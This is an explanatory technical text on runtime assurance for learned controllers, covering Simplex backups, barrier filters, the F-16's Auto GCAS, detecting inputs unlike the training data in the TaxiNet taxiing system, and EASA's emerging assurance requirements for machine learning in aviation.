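In the factory example, a simple rule limited the harm from trusting a bad forecast. Engineers can similarly limit the danger of a bad controller by letting the learned controller run the machine and keeping a simpler, verified controller ready to take over. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, explains that the system keeps the safety of one controller and gains the features of the other. Engineers call the design the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method for linear programmes.

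In a runtime assurance design, the learned controller proposes an action, a runtime monitor checks it, and a backup controller acts instead if the check fails. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that the safety proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the proof. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that a monitor keeps the risk of carrying out an unsafe proposal within a given limit for every possible learned controller if and only if the probability that its set of permitted actions contains an unsafe one is within that limit.

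### When the backup has to take over

The monitor has to act while the backup can still help. It therefore needs to know the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. For a car approaching a wall with full braking as the backup, a state is recoverable if

v² / (2b) ≤ d

where v is the speed, b the strongest braking and d the distance to the wall. At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres.

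The recoverable set depends on the backup. A weaker backup that brakes at 4 m/s² would need 50 metres to stop, so the monitor would have to take control from the network much earlier. The best possible backup gives the largest recoverable set, and no controller could prevent a violation from a state outside it.

The switching rule follows from this definition. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives it in this form:

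- Predict the state one step ahead if the learned controller's action goes through.
- If that state is recoverable, apply the action.
- Otherwise, apply the backup's action.

Suppose the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and the network's commands would hold the car at 20 m/s. At 27.1 metres from the wall, another step would bring the car to 25.1 metres, where it could still stop in time, so the monitor lets it continue. At 25.1 metres, another step would bring it to 23.1 metres, which is too close to stop, so the monitor applies the brakes and the car stops 10 centimetres from the wall. A monitor that checked only the current state would have let the car continue at 25.1 metres and hit the wall.

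The proof is by induction, as it is for the quadcopter's reserve plans. From a recoverable state, both the permitted actions and the backup's actions lead to another recoverable state.

Engineers can compute the recoverable set in advance and store it, as with the formula for the car, but the computation becomes intractable for complex systems with many variables. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that it reaches a known safe condition, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that this handles changing surroundings better, but that a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise and model errors. Like the proof for the aircraft networks, the simulation could miss a violation that occurs between two checks.

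### Changing the action as little as possible

Full braking at the last moment is safe but abrupt. A safety filter instead looks for the safe action closest to the one the network proposed. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For the car, h = 2bd − v², and the condition limits the acceleration u to

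u ≤ αh / (2v) − b

The table compares the two methods for a car travelling at 20 m/s, with α = 1 per second.

| Distance to the wall (m) | Switching rule | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No change | Accelerate by at most 2 m/s² |
| 45 | No change | Do not accelerate |
| 30 | No change | Brake by at least 6 m/s² |
| 25 | Brake by 8 m/s² | Brake by 8 m/s² |

The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. A larger α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. The filter also has to calculate derivatives and usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

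Researchers disagree about whether switching or barrier filters give smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues say that switching can make the action jump back and forth, which they call chatter, and that barrier filters remove it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the weaknesses of barrier filters and recommends Simplex for systems with little computing power. Both may be right, because a barrier filter's output varies smoothly in an exact continuous model, but a computer that updates the action only at intervals can overshoot the limit and correct it repeatedly. The 2026 paper also considers gradually blending the two controllers' outputs but finds such a handover hard to verify.

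Shielding applies the idea to systems with a finite list of states and actions. A program works out in advance which actions are safe in each state, and the shield blocks all others. For instance, a home battery that must keep half its charge for a power cut can't sell energy once it is down to half. Researchers also use shields during reinforcement learning, so that the algorithm can try different actions without breaking limits.

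### A backup for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on the F-16, uses the same architecture but takes over from a human pilot instead of a learned controller. It is designed to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, for example after strong acceleration has made them unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

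The only backup manoeuvre is to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at about 5 g. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now. When that path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot carries out the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The system is therefore checking by simulation whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable set, with a safety buffer added to the terrain.

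In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled it level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

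The developers therefore had to define "unnecessary". Test pilots dived at the ground under various conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on these flights, the developers decided that a recovery is unnecessary if the aircraft could have waited more than 1.5 seconds longer and still missed the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds. Errors in the terrain data, the position and the predicted manoeuvre all have to fit within this margin.

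Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If these had been independent samples of real emergencies, the true failure rate would be below 0.28% with 99% confidence. But the recoveries took place in planned tests, about 16 per flight, so they are weaker evidence about real emergencies than that figure suggests.

Air Combat Command had counted four in-service saves by May 2016. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. These counts don't show how many crashes the system failed to prevent. The often-quoted 98% is a design figure. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) says that the developers designed the system to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this kind.

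Evidence on nuisance activations is weaker. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to win their trust, but they give no rate of false alarms in service. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers have adjusted the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers since 2010, partly to reduce nuisance activations.

Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, which would make past accidents a poor guide to future ones. A network trained with a backup switched on could develop a similar habit, because the backup prevents the crashes from which the network would have learned to keep its distance.

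### Learned pilots with human backups

A human is the backup for a learned pilot on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents flew the aircraft through advanced fighter manoeuvres in 12 test flights in December 2022. The laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* calls the programme the first use of machine learning in flight-critical systems.

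More demanding tests followed in 2026. The Aviationist (2026) describes flights testing an agent that had learned in simulation to evade missiles, with test pilots on board who could disengage it. Defence Industry Europe reports that the campaign covered more than 100 test points and that students at the school assessed new algorithms for measuring how closely real flights match the simulation. According to Kohler of the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, agents used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft in April. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

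These flights show that learned controllers can fly a real fighter under supervision, but there were too few flights to establish a low failure rate. Even if all 27 intercepts were independent and fault-free, the true failure rate could be as high as 16% at the 99% confidence level used earlier.

A human backup also has no computed recoverable set. If a test pilot needs two seconds to notice a problem and take over, an aircraft at 400 knots travels about 400 metres in that time. A proof would have to account for this delay, and it is hard to establish a reliable upper limit on it.

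### A backup rule for the hybrid truck

The Ohio State truck shows what such a proof requires. On the US06 route, one of its learned agents let the 324 kWh battery fall below the 15% floor. A simple backup would run the generator at its full 240 kW until the charge recovers. The designer would still have to choose the charge at which the backup takes over.

At the US06 peak of 394 kW, the battery must supply 154 kW. Suppose a peak lasts at most five minutes. It then uses 154 × 5/60 = 12.8 kWh, or about 4% of the battery's capacity. The backup must therefore start when the charge reaches about 19%. In general, for a demand of P kilowatts that lasts T hours,

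starting charge = 15% + 100% × (P − 240) × T / 324

The table shows what happens if the backup starts at 19% and real conditions differ from the assumption.

| Demand (kW) | Duration (minutes) | Generator output (kW) | Final charge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 394 | 5 | 240 | 15.0 |
| 300 | 10 | 240 | 15.9 |
| 394 | 10 | 240 | 11.1 |
| 394 | 5 | 200 | 14.0 |

If the peak lasts ten minutes, the guarantee fails even though the backup works as designed. Limiting each peak isn't enough either. After a five-minute peak, a demand of 200 kW leaves 40 kW for recharging, so the battery needs 19 minutes to recover the lost charge. A second peak one minute after the first would break the guarantee. The guarantee holds only if, over any stretch of driving, the truck's total demand exceeds what the generator can supply in that time by no more than 12.8 kWh.

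With the backup, the 15% floor depends on this demand bound rather than on how a network responds to demands it never saw in training. Engineers can check the bound more easily than they can check the network's response. The motor can't draw more than 400 kW, so the shortfall never exceeds 160 kW, and a map shows how long the climbs on a route are. But if engineers take the bound from recorded trips, the guarantee again depends on future trips resembling past ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also places learned controllers under a Simplex layer and proposes calibrating its thresholds from tests, which would create the same dependence.

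A second backup could remove the need for the demand bound by limiting the motor to 240 kW once the charge falls to 15%. The generator can then cover the demand for as long as it works and has fuel. However, a loaded truck would slow down on a long climb, and whether that is acceptable depends on the traffic behind it.

### When the monitor or the backup fails

The switching rule requires the system's true state, but a truck's computer has to estimate the battery's charge from its current and voltage. If the estimate can be two percentage points too high, the backup must take over at an estimated charge of 21% instead of 19%. The usual remedy for sensor error is to treat the system as if it were in the worst state that the readings allow.

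A backup controller is harder to use well when the sensors don't reveal an important state. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and moving at 20 m/s. On a dry road it needs 25 metres to stop, so it can continue for now. On a slippery road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres and should already have started braking. If the sensors give the same readings on both roads, a monitor that lets the car continue on 90% of dry approaches will also let it continue on 90% of slippery ones.

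Wan and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Let r be the probability that the monitor permits an unsafe action in the dangerous state, and q the probability that it refuses the same action in the state where it is safe. Let δ be the total variation distance between the readings in the two states. Then

r + q + δ ≥ 1

If the readings differ slightly, with δ = 0.3, and the monitor is allowed to refuse the safe action at most 10% of the time, it will permit the unsafe one at least 60% of the time. A better algorithm can't avoid this. Engineers can add a sensor that measures grip, prove that the road is never slippery, or make the car always approach slowly enough for a slippery road.

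The backup can also fail. Its proof assumes a working machine, and Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical fault can change the dynamics enough that the original design no longer works. The last row of the truck table gives an example, a generator that has lost 40 kW. A faulty sensor can even make the backup dangerous. If the navigation unit fails, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore has to detect such faults and must not act while one is present, which leaves the pilot without protection. It also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

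Frequent switching causes wear even when every state remains safe. If the truck's backup releases control as soon as the charge rises above 19%, the learned controller may drain the battery again at once, and the engine will keep jumping between low and full power. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, as Auto GCAS does. If the truck's backup kept control until the charge reached 22%, it would replace the learned controller for about three minutes at a demand of 40 kW. The learned controller might then resume from a state that was rare in its training.

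### Safety without a bound on cost

The switching proof applies to every learned controller, even one that outputs random numbers, so it can't show that a particular controller is good. A car whose network always steers towards the wall would stay safe under a barrier filter, but it would stop in front of the wall and never reach its destination. Unlike the check for the quadcopter, the switching rule doesn't compare the predicted costs of two plans, so it sets no limit on the cost of a run. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should not replace confidence in the primary controller.

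An optimality gap measured without the backup doesn't describe the combined system. On the truck's training route, the dynamic programming solution used about 4.3 gallons and finished at 15.55% charge. If the backup makes the truck finish at 19%, the engine has to supply another 11 kWh, which takes about 0.75 gallons at 15 kWh a gallon. The energy remains in the battery for later, but fuel use on this trip rises by about 17%. The generator alone can cover every peak on that route, so the backup could have waited until the charge fell to 15% before taking over.

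As with the home battery's reserve for power cuts, engineers can run dynamic programming again with the 19% reserve to separate the loss it causes from the controller's own error. The loss from the reserve is the difference between the optimum without it and the optimum with it.

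## Detecting inputs the controller was not trained for

A monitor that determines when a backup must take over needs the system's state. If a neural network estimates that state from camera images, an unfamiliar image can make both the monitor and the controller act on a wrong estimate. Researchers have studied this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. Its neural network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A hand-written rule turns these estimates into a steering command.

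Engineers can't check this network the way they checked the collision-avoidance networks. Each input image contains 216,000 numbers, and nobody can specify exactly which images a runway can produce. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) notes that formal verification has difficulty with such high-dimensional problems. Engineers therefore also try to recognise unfamiliar inputs during operation.

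### What defeated TaxiNet

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran more than 4,000 simulations with random daytime hours, weather and starting positions. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers reran failed simulations using the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates, every run succeeded, so the errors came from the network and not the steering rule.

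The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it steered off the runway where another runway crossed it and hid the markings. It also became erratic on clear afternoons, although it worked very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the image shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

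Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions reached 83% and left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, but it still failed at the crossing.

### Monitors that measure the position another way

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors that Collins Aerospace built around TaxiNet. Three of them estimate the distance from the centreline without the network:

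- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and takes over if the other two are unavailable.

These monitors correct each other because their errors grow at different rates. A constant sideways velocity error of 0.05 m/s puts the GPS estimate 1.5 metres off after 30 seconds, so the vision monitor resets the GPS estimate whenever its own is better. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the inertial estimate 1.5 metres off after 17 seconds.

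The fourth monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. Its role, smaller than that of the other monitors, is to help the aircraft resume normal speed after an intervention. The decision to slow down or halt depends on the aircraft's predicted position.

To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both demonstrations and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the design can work, but not how often it does, because Cofer gives no detection or false-alarm rates. He also asks whether engineers can always find monitors that are easier to verify than the network. GPS can measure a runway's known position, but no second instrument can measure the right moment for a home battery to buy electricity.

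### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Without an independent measurement, a detector has to give each input a score for unfamiliarity and raise an alarm if the score is too high. One such score is the distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance d takes into account which inputs normally vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) measures how far an input x is from the average training input μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Suppose a home-battery controller reads the sunshine and the output of the solar panels, which have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, d is 2.1. If the sunshine is two above and the output two below, which snow on the panels could cause, d is 8.9, although each reading on its own is as common as in the first case.

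Distances between raw images mean little, because a harmless change in brightness alters every pixel. Detectors for camera images often use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists an airport image dataset among the tests of such detectors.

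Engineers can also score an input with an ensemble. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and measure how much the outputs differ. For example, five networks for the hybrid truck might request between 98 and 102 kW from the engine at a familiar demand, and between 150 and 240 kW at a demand that was not in the training data. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data do not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because all the networks have the same gaps in their training data. All five might request the generator's maximum of 240 kW even at an unfamiliar demand.

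Neither score is likely to notice a change in the machine if the controller's inputs stay ordinary. For this, engineers can train a model of the dynamics, predict the next state and compare it with the next measurement. If the truck's generator loses 40 kW, the battery ends each minute about 0.2 percentage points below the prediction. Sensor noise could hide an error of this size, so the detector adds up the errors:

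S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − k)

where e_t is the error in minute t and k is an allowance for normal errors. With k = 0.1, S grows by about 0.1 a minute and reaches an alarm threshold of 0.5 after five minutes. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, a paper by a company that sells such systems, use the prediction error of a learned model in a similar way to notice satellites that behave abnormally.

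### When only the sequence is unfamiliar

An energy controller often has only a few inputs, and a sequence of readings can be unusual even when each reading is ordinary. A rough calculation from the truck's fuel and battery use gives an average power demand of about 135 kW on its training route and 300 kW on US06. The varied training included momentary peaks of up to 325 kW, so a detector that checks one second at a time would accept 300 kW, even though no ten-minute stretch of training averaged that much.

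The detector should therefore score summaries of a period, such as the average demand over the last ten minutes, the highest demand and the change in battery charge. For a controller with three inputs, the Mahalanobis distance of these summaries takes little compute and is easy to inspect. This distance and the prediction error of a battery model together cover changes in both demand and dynamics. Adding an ensemble helps if the controller's response is complicated, but it requires training several networks. Autoencoders are mainly useful for images and other inputs with many dimensions.

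### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into an alarm with a limited rate of false alarms:

1. Collect n drives that were not used to train the controller or the detector, and calculate one score for each.
2. Choose the false-alarm rate ε to allow.
3. Sort the scores and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm if a new drive scores above the threshold.

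With 199 drives and ε = 5%, the threshold is the 190th smallest score. If the new drive is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 10/200, or 5%. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 drives.

The proof assumes that the drives are exchangeable, meaning every order of the same drives is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. The guarantee limits only false alarms on familiar drives, so it holds even for a score that is useless for detecting unfamiliar ones.

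Readings within one drive are not exchangeable. A 130-minute drive has 7,800 one-second readings, but they are not independent examples, because a headwind affects nearly all of them. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) avoid this problem when calculating safety margins for a robot near moving obstacles. They score each recorded episode by its largest forecast error, so one threshold covers every step of a new episode. Their theorem assumes that the obstacles do not react to the robot. In a hybrid truck, however, the controller's decisions change the battery charge, which is one of its later inputs, so engineers would have to collect new drives and set the threshold again after retraining the controller.

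### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and cause 95 alarms. The other 99,900 cause 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, come from unfamiliar inputs.

Catching more of the unfamiliar inputs barely increases the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught every one, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate and the proportion of inputs that are unfamiliar affect that share far more, as the table shows for a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

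| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | False-alarm rate (%) | Share of alarms that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 49 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 91 |

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on how disruptive an alarm is. At one reading a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives 36 false alarms an hour. That is far too many if each one stops an aircraft on a runway, but may be tolerable if each one only slows it for a moment. Cofer's design includes a slow mode partly for this reason. Slowing down also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

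Engineers can also require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million readings. But whatever caused the first false alarm, such as an unusual cloud, is often still there a second later. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models a guard for TaxiNet that takes a new picture whenever an image fails its check and aborts after several failures. In the model, each image has an 82.1% probability of passing, regardless of whether earlier images passed, so the probability of three failures in a row is 0.6%. But a shadow that made every image fail would cause an abort every time.

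### Unfamiliar is different from unsafe

An unfamiliar input can be harmless. Fremont and colleagues at first added artificial tyre marks to the runway, but dropped them because they had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. A detector that flagged every tyre mark would have stopped the aircraft unnecessarily.

A network can also give wrong answers on familiar inputs, which even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reject. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted TaxiNet's outputs into a few classes and tested it on 11,108 images that they treated as representative of normal use. The network put the aircraft's angle in the right class (straight, left or right) for 70.0% of them. It was least accurate when the aircraft pointed right, classifying about half of those images correctly.

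Their guard instead looks for patterns inside the network that had accompanied large errors. The network gets the angle class right for 76.0% of the images that pass, compared with 70.0% of all images. This improvement is limited. According to the published counts, the guard rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 images with the wrong angle class, or about a third. It also rejected 840 images with the correct angle class, which made up 42% of its 1,983 rejections, though some of those may have had a large position error.

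Whether an error matters also depends on the closed loop. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, give TaxiNet's steering command as

u = tan(−0.74 p − 0.44 θ)

where p is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres and θ the estimated angle in degrees. The aircraft settles where the command is zero. If the network's distance is always 1 metre too high, the aircraft ends up 1 metre off the centreline, which Boeing's requirement allows. If its angle is always 5 degrees too high, the aircraft ends up 3 metres off.

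Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a detector on failures of the whole system. They calculated the positions from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, for different times of day and cloud conditions, and trained a classifier to recognise simulated images from those positions. They report that it identified failures better than detectors based on the network's prediction error or uncertainty. However, a detector trained on known failures can also meet unfamiliar inputs. For example, it did poorly on failures caused by yellow runway lines, which its training images had not included.

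### Confidence far from the training data

A network's stated confidence is a tempting detector because it costs nothing extra. But confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose a network has learned the 25-cent battery rule and sells with a confidence of

1 / (1 + e^(−(p − 25)/5))

where p is the price in cents. At 30 cents it is 73% confident. At 50 cents, above every price in its training, it is 99.3% confident that the battery should sell, although the best action in hour 3 of day B is to buy.

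In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested many ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. Every method's estimates became less reliable as the test data differed more from the training data, though ensembles generally did best. The more recent TaxiNet comparison by Chakraborty and colleagues shows signs of the same weakness in a closed loop. Grosvenor and colleagues conclude that a model's own confidence is useful evidence but can't replace an independent check, because a model can give wrong outputs with high confidence in conditions missing from its training data.

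In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved for classifiers that no method can learn a nearly optimal detector for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, as when a dry road and a slippery one give the same readings. Another is that the training data contain no information about where unfamiliar inputs will lie. Fang and colleagues also proved that learning is possible under certain restrictions on the data, so every detection guarantee depends on some assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs are like.

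### Stopping when the demonstrations no longer settle the action

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, avoid this limit by using data from the new conditions and allowing the controller to stop. Their controller learns by copying an expert. The controller has full records of the expert's states and actions under the training dynamics, but only the expert's states under the new dynamics. For the truck, the new data could be battery charge and speed recorded on mountain routes, without the engine commands. The dynamics can change by any amount.

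When the expert and the candidate controllers choose actions without randomness, the method works as follows:

1. Find the candidates that match every recorded action of the expert, and choose one to run.
2. Use the state records from the new conditions to select a small group of the other matching candidates as validators.
3. At each step, continue if all validators would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

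The method resembles an ensemble whose members are selected so that they disagree early enough. A symmetry argument shows why a small group is enough. If 19 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution of candidates, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen controller on any given run. The challenger therefore disagrees before all the validators in at most 1 run in 20. Goel and colleagues extend this to challengers chosen by an adversary, and the real expert is one of the possible challengers.

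With enough data, the method guarantees with high probability that the controller rarely stops under the training conditions and that, under the new conditions, its expected cost before it stops is at most slightly higher than the expert's under the same stopping rule. The bounds on the stopping probability and the excess cost both shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded runs, so halving them takes about four times as many runs.

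The guarantee doesn't limit how often the controller stops under the new conditions. A controller that stopped at the first step of every mountain trip would satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything after the stop, including any loss from using the backup. The expert need not be optimal, so low regret relative to the expert doesn't mean a small optimality gap. The method also needs records of the expert under the new conditions, so it can't protect the first truck to encounter them.

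### Scoring each trip against the optimum afterwards

After each day or trip, engineers can compute the hindsight optimum from the record and calculate the gap between it and the controller's performance. A sudden rise in the gap shows that something has gone wrong, even if no detector flagged the inputs as unfamiliar. Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm don't trigger an alarm, because they don't widen the gap.

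A large gap can come from inputs the controller was not trained for, or from a day that was hard to predict. Running a simple hand-written rule on the same record helps to tell these causes apart, as with the hybrid vehicles. Engineers also have to keep the oracle's model up to date, as with the ageing battery.

How long it takes to notice a problem depends on its size. Suppose the daily shortfall against the optimum normally averages 10 cents with a standard deviation of 8, and the days are independent. To detect an increase of Δ cents with 95% probability and a 1% chance of a false alarm, engineers need to average over about

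(3.97 × 8 / Δ)²

days. An increase of 30 cents takes two days to detect, while one of 4 cents takes about nine weeks.

On day B, a detector that checks single prices raises no alarm in the first hour, because the price of 30 cents lies within the training range of 10 to 40 cents. It raises one in the second hour, when the price is 60 cents. A better rule that took over then could still earn 40 of the day's 70 cents. Scoring in the evening is too late to save any money on day B, but it shows the full loss of 70 cents, and engineers can correct the rule before the next day.

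Waiting until evening to detect a failure is usually acceptable for a battery that loses at most a few cents a day, but not for an aircraft. At TaxiNet's simulated speed of 5 m/s, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and heads 10 degrees away from it leaves a 20-metre-wide runway in less than 12 seconds. Such failures need a monitor that acts at once, preferably one that measures the aircraft's position independently.

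Delayed scores can still improve that monitor. Fremont and colleagues found the shadow problem by plotting the results of completed runs against the time of day, without any detector of unfamiliar images. Engineers can also store each trip's alarms with its later score, count how many alarms preceded a real loss and how many losses came without an alarm, and adjust the threshold accordingly.

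## What assurance standards ask of a learned controller

An engineer who has tested a controller and given it a backup still needs someone else to accept the result. In aviation, regulators such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make that decision. They require assurance, which means planned work and records that justify confidence in a system. Aviation has the most developed proposals for assuring learned components, but most are still drafts, and the industry's first standard for such components will leave out reinforcement learning.

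### Why code coverage fails for a network

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft. Under it, engineers write requirements for what the software must do, link every line of code to a requirement, and test each requirement. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Untested code points to a missing test or to a function that no requirement calls for.

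A programmer would write the 25-cent battery rule as two branches, one that buys below 25 cents and one that sells above. Each branch corresponds to a sentence in the requirements. A test at 20 cents runs only the first branch, so the coverage figure shows that a test is missing.

A network that has learned the same rule multiplies the price by stored weights, adds up the results and repeats this for each layer. No single weight represents "25 cents". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. A test at 20 cents would complete the coverage without showing what the network does at 60 cents.

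The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on the harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Level C is for failures with major effects, such as a much heavier workload for the crew, and level D for minor ones.

### Learning assurance

EASA addresses the traceability problem through learning assurance. Applicants must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component generalises, is robust and meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. EASA set out objectives for learning assurance in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, a non-binding document from March 2024.

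Aircraft development traditionally follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which turns the shape into a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what applicants have to do along the way:

- Define the operating domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it.
- Measure performance on independent data.
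- Give numerical bounds on how well the network generalises to new inputs.
- Test it with noise, small changes to the inputs and abnormal conditions.
- Record how each version of the network came about, from the raw data to the final weights.
- Show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not degraded it.

According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the latest draft of the concept paper, EASA treats the declared operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. For the hybrid truck, nobody could trace an engine command of 240 kW to a line in the requirements, but an engineer could check whether the power demand, battery charge and route lay within the declared range, and whether the training data covered that part of the range.

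Christensen and colleagues note that EASA expects stable behaviour across the whole domain, including edge cases, but that no finite test set can certify this for a large input space. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that how to meet the objectives is still an open question, because EASA does not specify the tools or processes.

A numerical bound on generalisation can also be far weaker than it looks. Suppose engineers test a network on 10,000 independent inputs and find no errors. They can claim with 99% confidence that it is wrong on at most 0.046% of inputs from the same distribution. At one decision a second, that allows up to 1.7 wrong outputs an hour. For large aeroplanes, the usual limit is one failure with major effects per 100,000 flight hours. If every wrong output caused such a failure, the engineers would need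 about 1.7 billion independent test inputs to show that the network meets this limit. Most wrong outputs are harmless or get corrected a second later, but the bound does not measure how many are.

### EASA's proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. It covers data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply this general framework to specific fields of aviation. In May 2026, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* still concerned aerodromes.

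In answers to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the proposal would require organisations to define an operating domain for each system and show that their data accurately represent it. They would have to verify performance and robustness before deployment, then choose measurable indicators and watch for deviations in service. The specifications would at first limit how critical a learned system may be, and they would not allow it to keep learning in operation. Engineers could still retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

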